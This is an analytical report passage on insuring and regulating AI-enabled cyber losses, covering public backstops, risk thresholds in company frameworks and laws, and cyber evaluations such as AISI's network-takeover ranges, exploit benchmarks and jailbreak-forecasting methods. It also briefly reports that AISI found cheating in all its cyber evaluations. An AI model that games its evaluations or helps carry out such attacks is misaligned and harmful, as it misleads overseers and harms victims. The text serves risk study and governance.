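A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The Swiss Re Institute and LSE argue that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed private capacity "by definition". Hinton reports that they recommend combining public money with insurance, reinsurance and capital-market investments. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in this arrangement, because the remaining cover is safer to sell if the government takes the worst losses.

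For example, insurers might pay the first $10 billion of insured losses from an event and a tenth of any losses above that, with the government paying the rest. If the event caused $50 billion in insured losses, insurers would pay $14 billion and the government $36 billion. Insurers could then offer higher limits without risking insolvency, and would still lose money when their customers' defences failed.

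CSIS proposes that the US Congress prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. It cites the schemes created for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, when private insurers would not cover the largest losses alone. But the US has roughly a hundred nuclear reactors, at known sites under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Officials would find it harder to decide which AI losses qualify and how much each company should pay first than they did for nuclear accidents.

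Others doubt that insurance markets need this much help. Abraham and Sharkey predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover much of it and specialised cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Their argument concerns AI liability in general, so it does not settle whether insurers could survive one event that affects thousands of customers. Johansmeyer's finding that recent cyber catastrophes were relatively small is a more direct reason to doubt that a backstop is needed.

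The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Currat and colleagues warn that insurers and policyholders could rely on public support instead of improving their risk management. They recommend that insurers keep part of the risk and that governments require strong security from anyone who benefits. They also warn that a rescue funded entirely by government after the event would weaken the incentive to improve security. Moral hazard therefore remains without a formal backstop if companies expect a rescue anyway.

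Security requirements help only if someone can check them. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers applied their security requirements inconsistently and competed more on price and breadth of cover. CSIS therefore recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risk. An AI developer has less financial reason to prevent defects in its model if taxpayers cover the resulting losses and its contracts limit its liability to a year's fees. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, which would make them pay for some of that risk in advance.

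## Should safety thresholds target extreme events or expected harm?

To prevent losses, companies and governments set thresholds for when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. Most cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. Laws that put a figure on harm usually count only the harm from one incident, so a model that causes millions of small losses could stay below the threshold even if it did more damage on average than one that might cause a catastrophe.

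### Thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

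OpenAI's High and Critical levels roughly match two of the rival views of AI's effect on cyber losses. OpenAI associates the High level with more frequent attacks of existing kinds, and the Critical level with catastrophe, such as a single actor hacking military or industrial systems.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm does not have to come from a single incident. But OpenAI tracks a type of capability most closely only if the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, a condition that fits a destructive worm better than a gradual rise in fraud.

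GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without giving a probability, and released the model on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The capability threshold determined that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but the decision to release it depended on a judgement about the remaining risk. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework by then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

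A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The upper two of its three cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI's own dollar figure for severe harm is hundreds of times higher.

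The single-incident test comes from SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar one. Under the EU code, companies instead assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". GovAI thinks this wording could cover AI that helps criminals carry out many smaller attacks.

The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) lists no new cyber threshold among its changes up to late May. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic says it sorts models into tiers by capability.

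Google DeepMind comes closest to setting an expected-harm threshold. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework sets the threshold at a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold does not define how much harm is severe.

| Framework or law | Cyber threshold | Harm it refers to | Numerical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
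| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Two capability levels | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three capability tiers | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None | Existential threats or global destabilisation | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | One capability level | "Severe" expected harm, with no figure | None |
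| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Left to developers | Harm from a single incident, with a $1 billion figure in California | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to developers | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, with no figure | None |

If a threshold doesn't specify a probability, it is unclear how likely a disaster must be for the threshold to apply. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion attack is surely a "material" risk, but a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance is.

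### Weaknesses of the industry thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of probabilities as one of five weaknesses in company frameworks. Most thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as risky. This makes it hard to measure how close a model is to the line or to adjust the assessment as new evidence arrives.

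Many thresholds also depend on undefined words. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" and Amazon to "material uplift", but evaluators can't tell from either word how large an effect to look for. A few companies are more specific. The AI developer Magic uses a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, and Meta refers to flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later dropped that measure.

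Another problem is that companies often use existing AI models as the baseline for judging a new one, instead of a world without AI. If each of five successive models raised losses by 10%, each would look like a modest change from the one before, but together they would raise losses by 61%. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal.

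Thresholds may also leave out how skilled the user is. A model that cannot help a novice break into a well-defended network might still help an expert do so, and a test with novices would miss that.

The criticism most relevant to choosing between extreme events and expected harm is that companies focus too much on novel, spectacular attacks. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model taking over a fully patched company network by itself, which in January 2026 they considered unlikely. Such a takeover looks more likely now, because OpenAI's newest models have taken over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. But the broader criticism still applies, since thresholds for such attacks can miss gradual improvements in the methods criminals use every day.

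Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, as Murray and colleagues do in their models for SaferAI. Analysts can use these networks to combine test results, attack data and expert judgement, then update the estimate when any of them changes.

They apply the method to phishing, an ordinary crime that most company thresholds do not mention. They look at how AI could produce more convincing messages, tailor them to each target, automate the attackers' infrastructure and increase the number of attacks. They also consider how AI could help defenders.

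A small example shows how such a network works. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model gives criminals strong help with phishing. If it does, there is a 50% chance that phishing losses will rise by at least a fifth, and if it does not, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of such a rise is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

The developer then runs an experiment and finds that people click on the model's messages as often as on messages written by experts. Suppose this result has an 80% chance if the model gives strong help and a 20% chance if it does not. The probability of strong help rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability of a large rise in losses goes from 22% to 35%. If better email filters then halved the chance of a large rise when the model gives strong help, the overall probability of a large rise would fall to 19%.

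Under a simple capability threshold, the model would count as risky after the experiment, regardless of any change to the filters. A risk threshold could limit the chance of a large rise in losses to, say, 25%, and the model would then pass with the better filters in place. But someone has to estimate every number in the network to apply a risk threshold. Experts who disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more will give different answers, though they can use the network to see which numbers they disagree about.

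### A $100 billion rise without a catastrophe

GovAI estimated that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, partly so that companies could decide how large an increase should trigger action. The researchers reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then built their own from a UK government survey of businesses, a US academic survey of individuals, and figures for security spending. They scaled the results of both surveys up to the world.

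A 20% increase in cyber losses would add $100 billion a year. GovAI says some companies treat that level of damage as a reason for extra safeguards. It also says criminals could cause the increase by using existing methods more efficiently. No single attack would have to be unusually large.

The percentage increase needed to add $100 billion to annual cybercrime losses is uncertain because current losses are uncertain. If they are only $100 billion, the low end of GovAI's 90% interval, they would have to double. If they are $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough.

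GovAI does not think anyone could detect a gradual, AI-driven increase directly. Repeating the same survey every year might reveal a trend even if its estimate of the total were wrong, but victims under-report cybercrime and definitions of it keep changing. Even a clear 20% rise would not show how much of it AI had caused. GovAI suggests looking for indirect signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals discussing AI tools in online forums and changes in how many people fraud operations employ.

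### Three imaginary models

The difference between limiting extreme events and limiting expected harm is easiest to see with three imaginary AI models.

Model A makes ransomware attacks slightly more common. It adds 4,000 attacks a year that cost $250,000 each, for a guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year.

Model B has no effect on ordinary crime but creates a 1% chance each year of a worm that causes $100 billion in damage. Its expected harm is also $1 billion a year.

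Model C helps criminals commit 2 million extra frauds a year, at an average cost of $10,000. The total is $20 billion a year, 20 times the expected harm of either A or B.

A rule that covers only single incidents costing more than $1 billion would flag B, if a 1% chance counts as material. It would not flag A or C, although C does by far the most harm on average. C would raise the world's cybercrime losses by about 4% on GovAI's estimate, which is too little to detect directly.

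A limit of $5 billion a year on expected harm would instead catch C and pass B. Neither rule would catch A. Whether B or C is more dangerous depends on the average cost, how the harm affects its victims, and how society can respond.

### The case for limiting extreme events

A very large loss can destroy the institutions that would normally absorb it. If insurers covered a fifth of the damage from B's worm, they would owe $20 billion at once, more than the $15.3 billion they collected in cyber premiums worldwide in 2024. The same share of the losses from C would be $4 billion a year, which they could charge for in advance.

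If bank or insurer failures doubled the cost of the worm to $200 billion, B's expected harm would rise to $2 billion a year. A complete estimate of expected harm would include these further losses, so they do not by themselves justify a separate limit on extreme events. A separate limit becomes more useful if analysts tend to leave such losses out because they are hard to estimate.

Frequent losses also give people a chance to correct a mistake. If investigators linked C to a wave of fraud after three months and its developer blocked that use, the damage would stop at about $5 billion. The first clear evidence against B might be the $100 billion attack itself. This argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them. It is weaker for C than it first appears, because GovAI doubts that anyone could detect such an increase in total losses. Investigators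 would need evidence from individual cases.

Another reason to limit extreme events separately is that their losses are harder to pool. Insurance or a bank's refund scheme can spread the losses from 2 million separate frauds across a large population. Pooling works much less well for an attack that hits many customers at once, and it can even increase the chance of a large payment when the losses have a heavy enough tail.

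There are also moral reasons for caution about extreme events. A society may decide not to accept a 1% yearly chance of disaster, even if the average loss is low. People who never agreed to the risk, including those in countries without an AI industry, would bear part of the loss.

### The case for limiting expected harm

Expected harm already includes extreme events. Model B's expected loss of $1 billion a year comes entirely from a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Treating B as worse than A therefore means giving more weight to a dollar lost in a catastrophe than to a dollar lost in an ordinary attack, and supporters of a tail limit have to justify that extra weight.

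Victims of small crimes have a strong claim to equal treatment. A family that loses its $10,000 in savings suffers just as much whether it is the only victim that day or one of a million. It may suffer more than a large company that loses $10 million. If extreme losses should be avoided because they ruin people, then each victim's loss relative to their wealth matters more than the size of the event. By that measure, many small frauds could do more harm than one expensive attack on large companies.

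The probability of an event that has never happened is also easier to dispute than the number of frauds. If a developer puts the yearly chance of B's worm at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 5%, their estimates of its expected harm will be $100 million and $5 billion. A company that wants to release the model has an incentive to prefer the lower figure. For C, the developer and the critic could check many of their assumptions against actual cases.

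But a limit on expected harm does not avoid the dispute about B, because B's expected harm depends on the same probability. The problem is worse if the tail index α is 1 or less, since the expected loss then depends mostly on the assumed maximum. A limit on the chance of losing more than $10 billion would still require an estimate of that chance, but not of how far losses could exceed $10 billion.

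A limit on expected harm also needs a time period. Six to twelve months would be long enough to include a wave of fraud, instead of counting one incident at a time. At a steady rate, C would cause $10 billion in harm within six months. A much longer period would make it harder to attribute harm to one model, because defenders would adapt and competitors would probably release models with similar abilities. But criminals may need time to adopt a new tool, and if C's harm built up slowly over two years, a six-month estimate would miss most of it.

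GovAI notes that AI could leave people better off overall if it helped defenders more than criminals. A rule based on expected harm can subtract the losses that a model prevents, while most rules about extreme events do not. The expected-harm rule is therefore a fairer way to judge useful models, but it could let benefits to some people offset serious harm to others.

### Limits that depend on the size of an event

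Safety engineers have long had to decide how much less likely a disaster must be than an ordinary accident. They often use an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people on logarithmic axes. In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a similar curve as a limit for nuclear reactors, under which larger radioactive releases had to be less likely.

Regulators compare a site's curve with a limit line. For a financial loss of size x, such a line has the form

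F(x) ≤ C / x^b,

where F(x) is the yearly frequency of losses of at least x, C sets the height of the line, and its slope on the chart is −b.

A line with a slope of −1 is neutral to size because a loss ten times as large must be ten times less likely. If losses followed the line exactly, each tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, would add the same amount to the expected loss.

A steeper line reflects an aversion to large events. With a slope of −2, a loss ten times as large must be 100 times less likely. A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals uses this slope. It allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in 10 million years.

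If a regulator applied a slope of −1 to AI-enabled cyberattacks and allowed one loss of $100 million or more a year, it would allow a loss of $1 billion or more once in ten years, $10 billion or more once in a century, and $100 billion or more once in 1,000 years. B's worm, with a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, would have ten times the allowed probability.

A heavy tail eventually crosses such a line, even if it starts well below it. Suppose AI adds one loss of at least $100 million every five years, a fifth of what the line allows. If these losses follow a power law with an α of 0.65, as in some of the estimates from public databases, then

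F(x) = 0.2 × ($100 million / x)^0.65.

For a loss ten times as large, the frequency limit falls by a factor of ten, but the actual frequency falls by a factor of only about 4.5. The two are equal at about $10 billion, so at $100 billion, losses are more than twice as frequent as the limit allows.

The same happens with any α below 1, unless something limits the size of a loss before the curve reaches the line. Making losses rarer only moves the crossing point further out. If no attack in this example could cost more than $5 billion, the curve would never cross the line.

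With an α of 1.24, the figure from French police data, the frequency falls faster than a limit line with a slope of −1, so the curve stays below it. If the line started at the same point but had a slope of −2, the curve would cross it at about $830 million. In general, a power-law tail eventually crosses any line steeper than itself.

A regulator who adopts such a line has to decide how far it extends. If it stops at some amount, the regulator ignores larger losses. If it continues indefinitely, a tail with an α below 1 will exceed it unless safeguards limit the size of the largest attack. Measures that limit how far an attack can spread can therefore be worth more than measures that make attacks less frequent.

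Limit lines also ignore small events. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, and a line starting at $100 million would miss every loss from A and C. If the line extended down to $10,000, it would allow only 10,000 frauds of at least that size a year, far fewer than C's 2 million. But A would also exceed the longer line, because it causes 4,000 attacks of $250,000 and the line allows 400.

### A two-part rule

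A simpler way to cover both problems is to set two limits, one on expected harm and one on the chance of an extreme event. For example, a model could be allowed to add no more than $5 billion a year in expected harm and no more than a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that costs over $10 billion.

The fourth model in the table, D, represents the strict claim that AI makes extreme losses worse without changing the average. It helps defenders prevent $1 billion a year in ordinary losses but, like B, creates a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack.

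| Model | Net expected harm per year | Chance of an event over $10 billion | Limit on expected harm | Limit on extreme events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more ransomware | $1 billion | None | Passes | Passes |
| B: a rare worm | $1 billion | 1% | Passes | Fails |
| C: many small frauds | $20 billion | None | Fails | Passes |
| D: fewer ordinary losses, a rare worm | Zero | 1% | Passes | Fails |

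The combined rule stops B, C and D and allows A. If the variance claim is right, a limit on net expected harm alone would allow models like D, which make catastrophes more likely. If AI mainly makes attacks more frequent, a limit on extreme events alone would allow models like C. The evidence does not yet settle which view is right, so a regulator has reason to use both limits.

The rule has two gaps. A model that created a 50% yearly chance of a $9 billion attack would pass both parts, because the attack would fall below $10 billion and the expected harm would be $4.5 billion. A model with a 0.1% chance of a $4 trillion attack would also pass, with an expected harm of $4 billion. Adding limits at several sizes, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, would close the first gap, and a much stricter limit for losses above $1 trillion would close the second. With enough limits, the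 rule would become an F–N line with a separate cap on expected harm.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that each field requires firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events as well as estimates of the probability of others. They suggest that AI developers should model their risks, independent experts should audit the results, and regulators should compare those results with limits set in advance.

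The parallel with the two-part rule is inexact because a 0.1% limit is weaker than a guarantee. Touzet and colleagues think guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, since developers train them instead of designing each part and cannot fully explain how the models work. They also point out that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it.

Companies are moving towards more structured arguments about risk, but these do not necessarily include the numbers that a two-part rule would need. In September 2026 OpenAI was developing a framework for safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a goal to work towards, because it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case needs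 a separate risk model, because it is not meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is.

Limits on individual models also don't cap the combined risk from all models. If ten models each added a 0.1% chance per year of a separate catastrophe, the total would be about 1% a year, the same as B. But if all ten gave attackers the same ability, withdrawing one would barely reduce the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic raised the related problem that a company that paused alone could let less careful developers set the pace. For that reason, it rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy included a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in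 time.

Regulators would also have to decide what to do when estimates vary widely. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. An equivalent rule for a risk limit would require the high end of the estimated range to fall below the limit. In the worm study, the high end of each 90% interval for expected damage was 10 to 100 times the low end. A regulator who used the high end could therefore block a model whose most likely effect was well within the limit, while one who used the median would allow some models whose true risk was far above it.

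## What should tests of AI models measure?

To judge whether a model makes extreme losses more likely, a regulator would need to know how many organisations an attacker using it could harm at once, and how long recovery would take. Most cyber tests measure whether a model can exploit one flaw or break into one network. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should combine such results with an analysis of how attackers operate and how much damage they could do.

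### Why an average score can mislead

Evaluators usually report how often a model succeeds. But an attacker can try again after a failure, so a low success rate can still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 5% success rate therefore becomes a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

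Repeated attempts help less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose a model always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the other 19. Its average success rate is also 5%, but 20 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only a 5% chance of producing at least one success. If the model instead has a 10% chance per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the rest, that figure is 44%.

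An average score also may not show whether many victims would suffer losses together. Suppose criminals use a model once against each of 4,000 policyholders in Gen Re's book. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of success, about 200 firms lose $250,000 each, for a total of $50 million. But if all 4,000 firms run the same program, the 5% could be the chance that the model finds a flaw that works against all of them. The expected loss is still $50 million, but there is now a one-in-20 chance of losing $1 billion.

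A model's best run matters most when many targets share a flaw, because attackers need to find the flaw only once, but its average run matters more when each victim requires new work. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to test the model on many targets and check whether a method that works on one also works on others.

### Best and average runs in the UK trials

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.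 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview completed less than 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to complete a full takeover. The average is useful because an attacker who gets halfway may still steal data, but it does little to show that a full takeover has become possible.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the earlier version had failed to complete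 it.

AISI also estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. An attacker who can retry may be able to complete considerably longer tasks, because a 7.7% success rate per attempt gives an 80% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

Results also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that a single score doesn't show this. In one set of tests, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with larger budgets. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is adequate if extra spending barely changes it, and that otherwise the measure should account for spending. For an attacker, one such measure is the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an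 attempt costs $1,000 and works 30% of the time, a success costs about $3,300.

Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI also analysed 6,390 records of agents' work in earlier safety tests and found refusals and problems with tools, either of which can lower a score even when the model is able to do the task.

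### A harder network

By December 2026, the strongest models' best and average runs barely differed in whether they succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

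Runs differed in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers they were supposed to go through.

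The network was unusual. It was small and had no cloud identity services or real users, its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. AISI notes that the results could also understate the risk, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might help the models. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

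Active defenders can force an attacker to change plans. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a test by human experts working for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. One organisation's security team isolated the first three compromised computers within 20 minutes, which blocked the testers' original route. When the test resumed on the assumption that an attacker already had access, the testers still found ways to reach privileged systems.

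An attack's speed matters more when defenders are trying to stop it. Suppose defenders have a constant chance per hour of stopping an attack and take eight hours on average to do so. Cutting the time an attack needs from 15.4 hours to 5.3 would then raise its chance of finishing from 15% to 52%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests, and AISI was already developing cyber ranges with active defences.

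Even a realistic test of one network would reveal little about harm across many. AISI's 12 runs were repeated attempts on the same network, so they cannot show how success varies between networks. The task was to gain administrative control, and the test did not measure how much damage the models could then do. At $168 each, 4,000 similar attacks would cost about $670,000, so detection might limit an attacker more than cost would. But the attacks could be spread over months. For thousands of firms to suffer losses on the same day, an attacker would probably need a method that works on many networks with little change, and Zero Energy does not test for that.

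### Measurements that bear on extreme losses

The cost of a shared attack depends on several factors that multiply:

loss = N × u × s × d × c

Here N is the number of organisations that use the same software or provider, u is the share that are unprotected when the attack arrives, s is the chance that the attack works on each unprotected organisation, d is the number of days a victim takes to recover, and c is the cost per day. If 4,000 of Gen Re's policyholders use a program, half have not installed the fix, the attack works on 60% of that half, and each victim loses $25,000 a day for ten days, the total loss is $300 million.

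A network trial mainly provides evidence about s, and only for networks like the one in the test. If better models raised s from 60% to 100%, the loss would rise to $500 million. If victims also recovered in five days instead of ten, it would fall to $250 million.

How often such an attack occurs depends partly on whether models can exploit very widely used software. ExploitBench tests this with 20 serious flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to the security company MindFort. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included information about the older ones.

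A separate test on real systems also shows a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This count gives every challenge equal weight, whether the software runs on a thousand computers or a billion. To help assess the risk of extreme losses, evaluators could also report how many computers run each program and whether the exploit meets the other conditions in Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit.

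Recovery time gets much less attention. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (POWER Magazine, 2026) contrasts the 15 minutes AI can take to exploit a flaw with the months utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy, which contributed the article, sells equipment to utilities and so has a commercial interest in the problem. If the contrast is accurate, tests that stop when a model gains control leave out most of what determines the cost.

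| Quantity | Evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to exploit very widely used software | Tests on real browsers and other systems | The number of computers each exploit could affect |
| Number of targets reachable at once | Rough counts from market shares and internet scans | Tests of whether one method works across many networks |
| Time to attack compared with time to patch | VulnCheck's records of when exploitation begins | Matching data on how quickly users install each fix |
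| Shared dependence on one provider | Insurers' maps of their customers' suppliers | Reliable data on the suppliers' own suppliers |
| Recovery time | Individual incidents and insurance claims | Recovery times when many victims need help at once |

Only the first of these is mainly a property of the AI model. Evaluators can help measure the second and third, but most of the data will have to come from software companies, insurers and the organisations at risk.

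The number of people who can use a model also affects how often attacks occur. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027.

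### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A safeguard that works in testing may still fail when millions of people use a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 requests would be 83%. In practice, some prompts work far better than others, so the risk depends heavily on the most effective ones.

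In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare harmful outputs with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful output. A prompt that didn't produce that output in testing might still do so once in 10,000 tries.

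They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They then assume that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln P(score > s) = as + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is their forecast for the most effective of n prompts.

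On this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test of 1,000 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent, which is proportional to −ln p, has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to about 1.8, so the best of 100,000 prompts would work about once in 60 tries.

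Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

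A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. As with losses, ordinary cases are a poor guide to the most extreme ones. But the extreme-value method uses only the ten highest scores, which makes its forecasts sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

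Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces a harmful output. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Criminals can learn from refusals and change their approach, but the experiments did not cover this. They also went no further than about 1,000 times the size of the initial test, while popular models receive billions of requests.

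### From rare outputs to rare losses

A forecast of harmful outputs could help a developer decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. It cannot by itself predict extreme losses, because the size of a loss depends on what happens after the output. The same working exploit could cause no damage if the victim has already installed the fix, or billions of dollars' worth if thousands of firms have not.

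Outputs and losses also have different kinds of tails. The probability of eliciting an output cannot exceed 100%, whereas the upper limit on financial losses is unknown. A model's rarest output also may not cause the largest loss. For example, a familiar attack on a provider that thousands of firms depend on could cost far more than an ingenious attack on one firm.

One success can also make others more likely. If a criminal finds a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards and shares it, thousands of others can use it immediately. A forecast that assumes prompts succeed independently would underestimate the chance of many harmful outputs on the same day, even if it correctly predicted when the first would appear.

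The method would also be expensive for complete cyberattacks. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for most prompts. Doing the same for 1,000 starting instructions on Zero Energy would take 100,000 runs, or $16.8 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. That model already succeeds every time with its safeguards off, so the method would have no rare successes to forecast. It would be more useful for estimating how often the safeguards fail.

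### Tests for ordinary fraud

Tests designed to detect only extreme events could miss steady growth in fraud, which might do more total harm. AISI has also tested models for this kind of misuse. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses long conversations based on common crimes, including romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the 14 models in the study gave little practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards.

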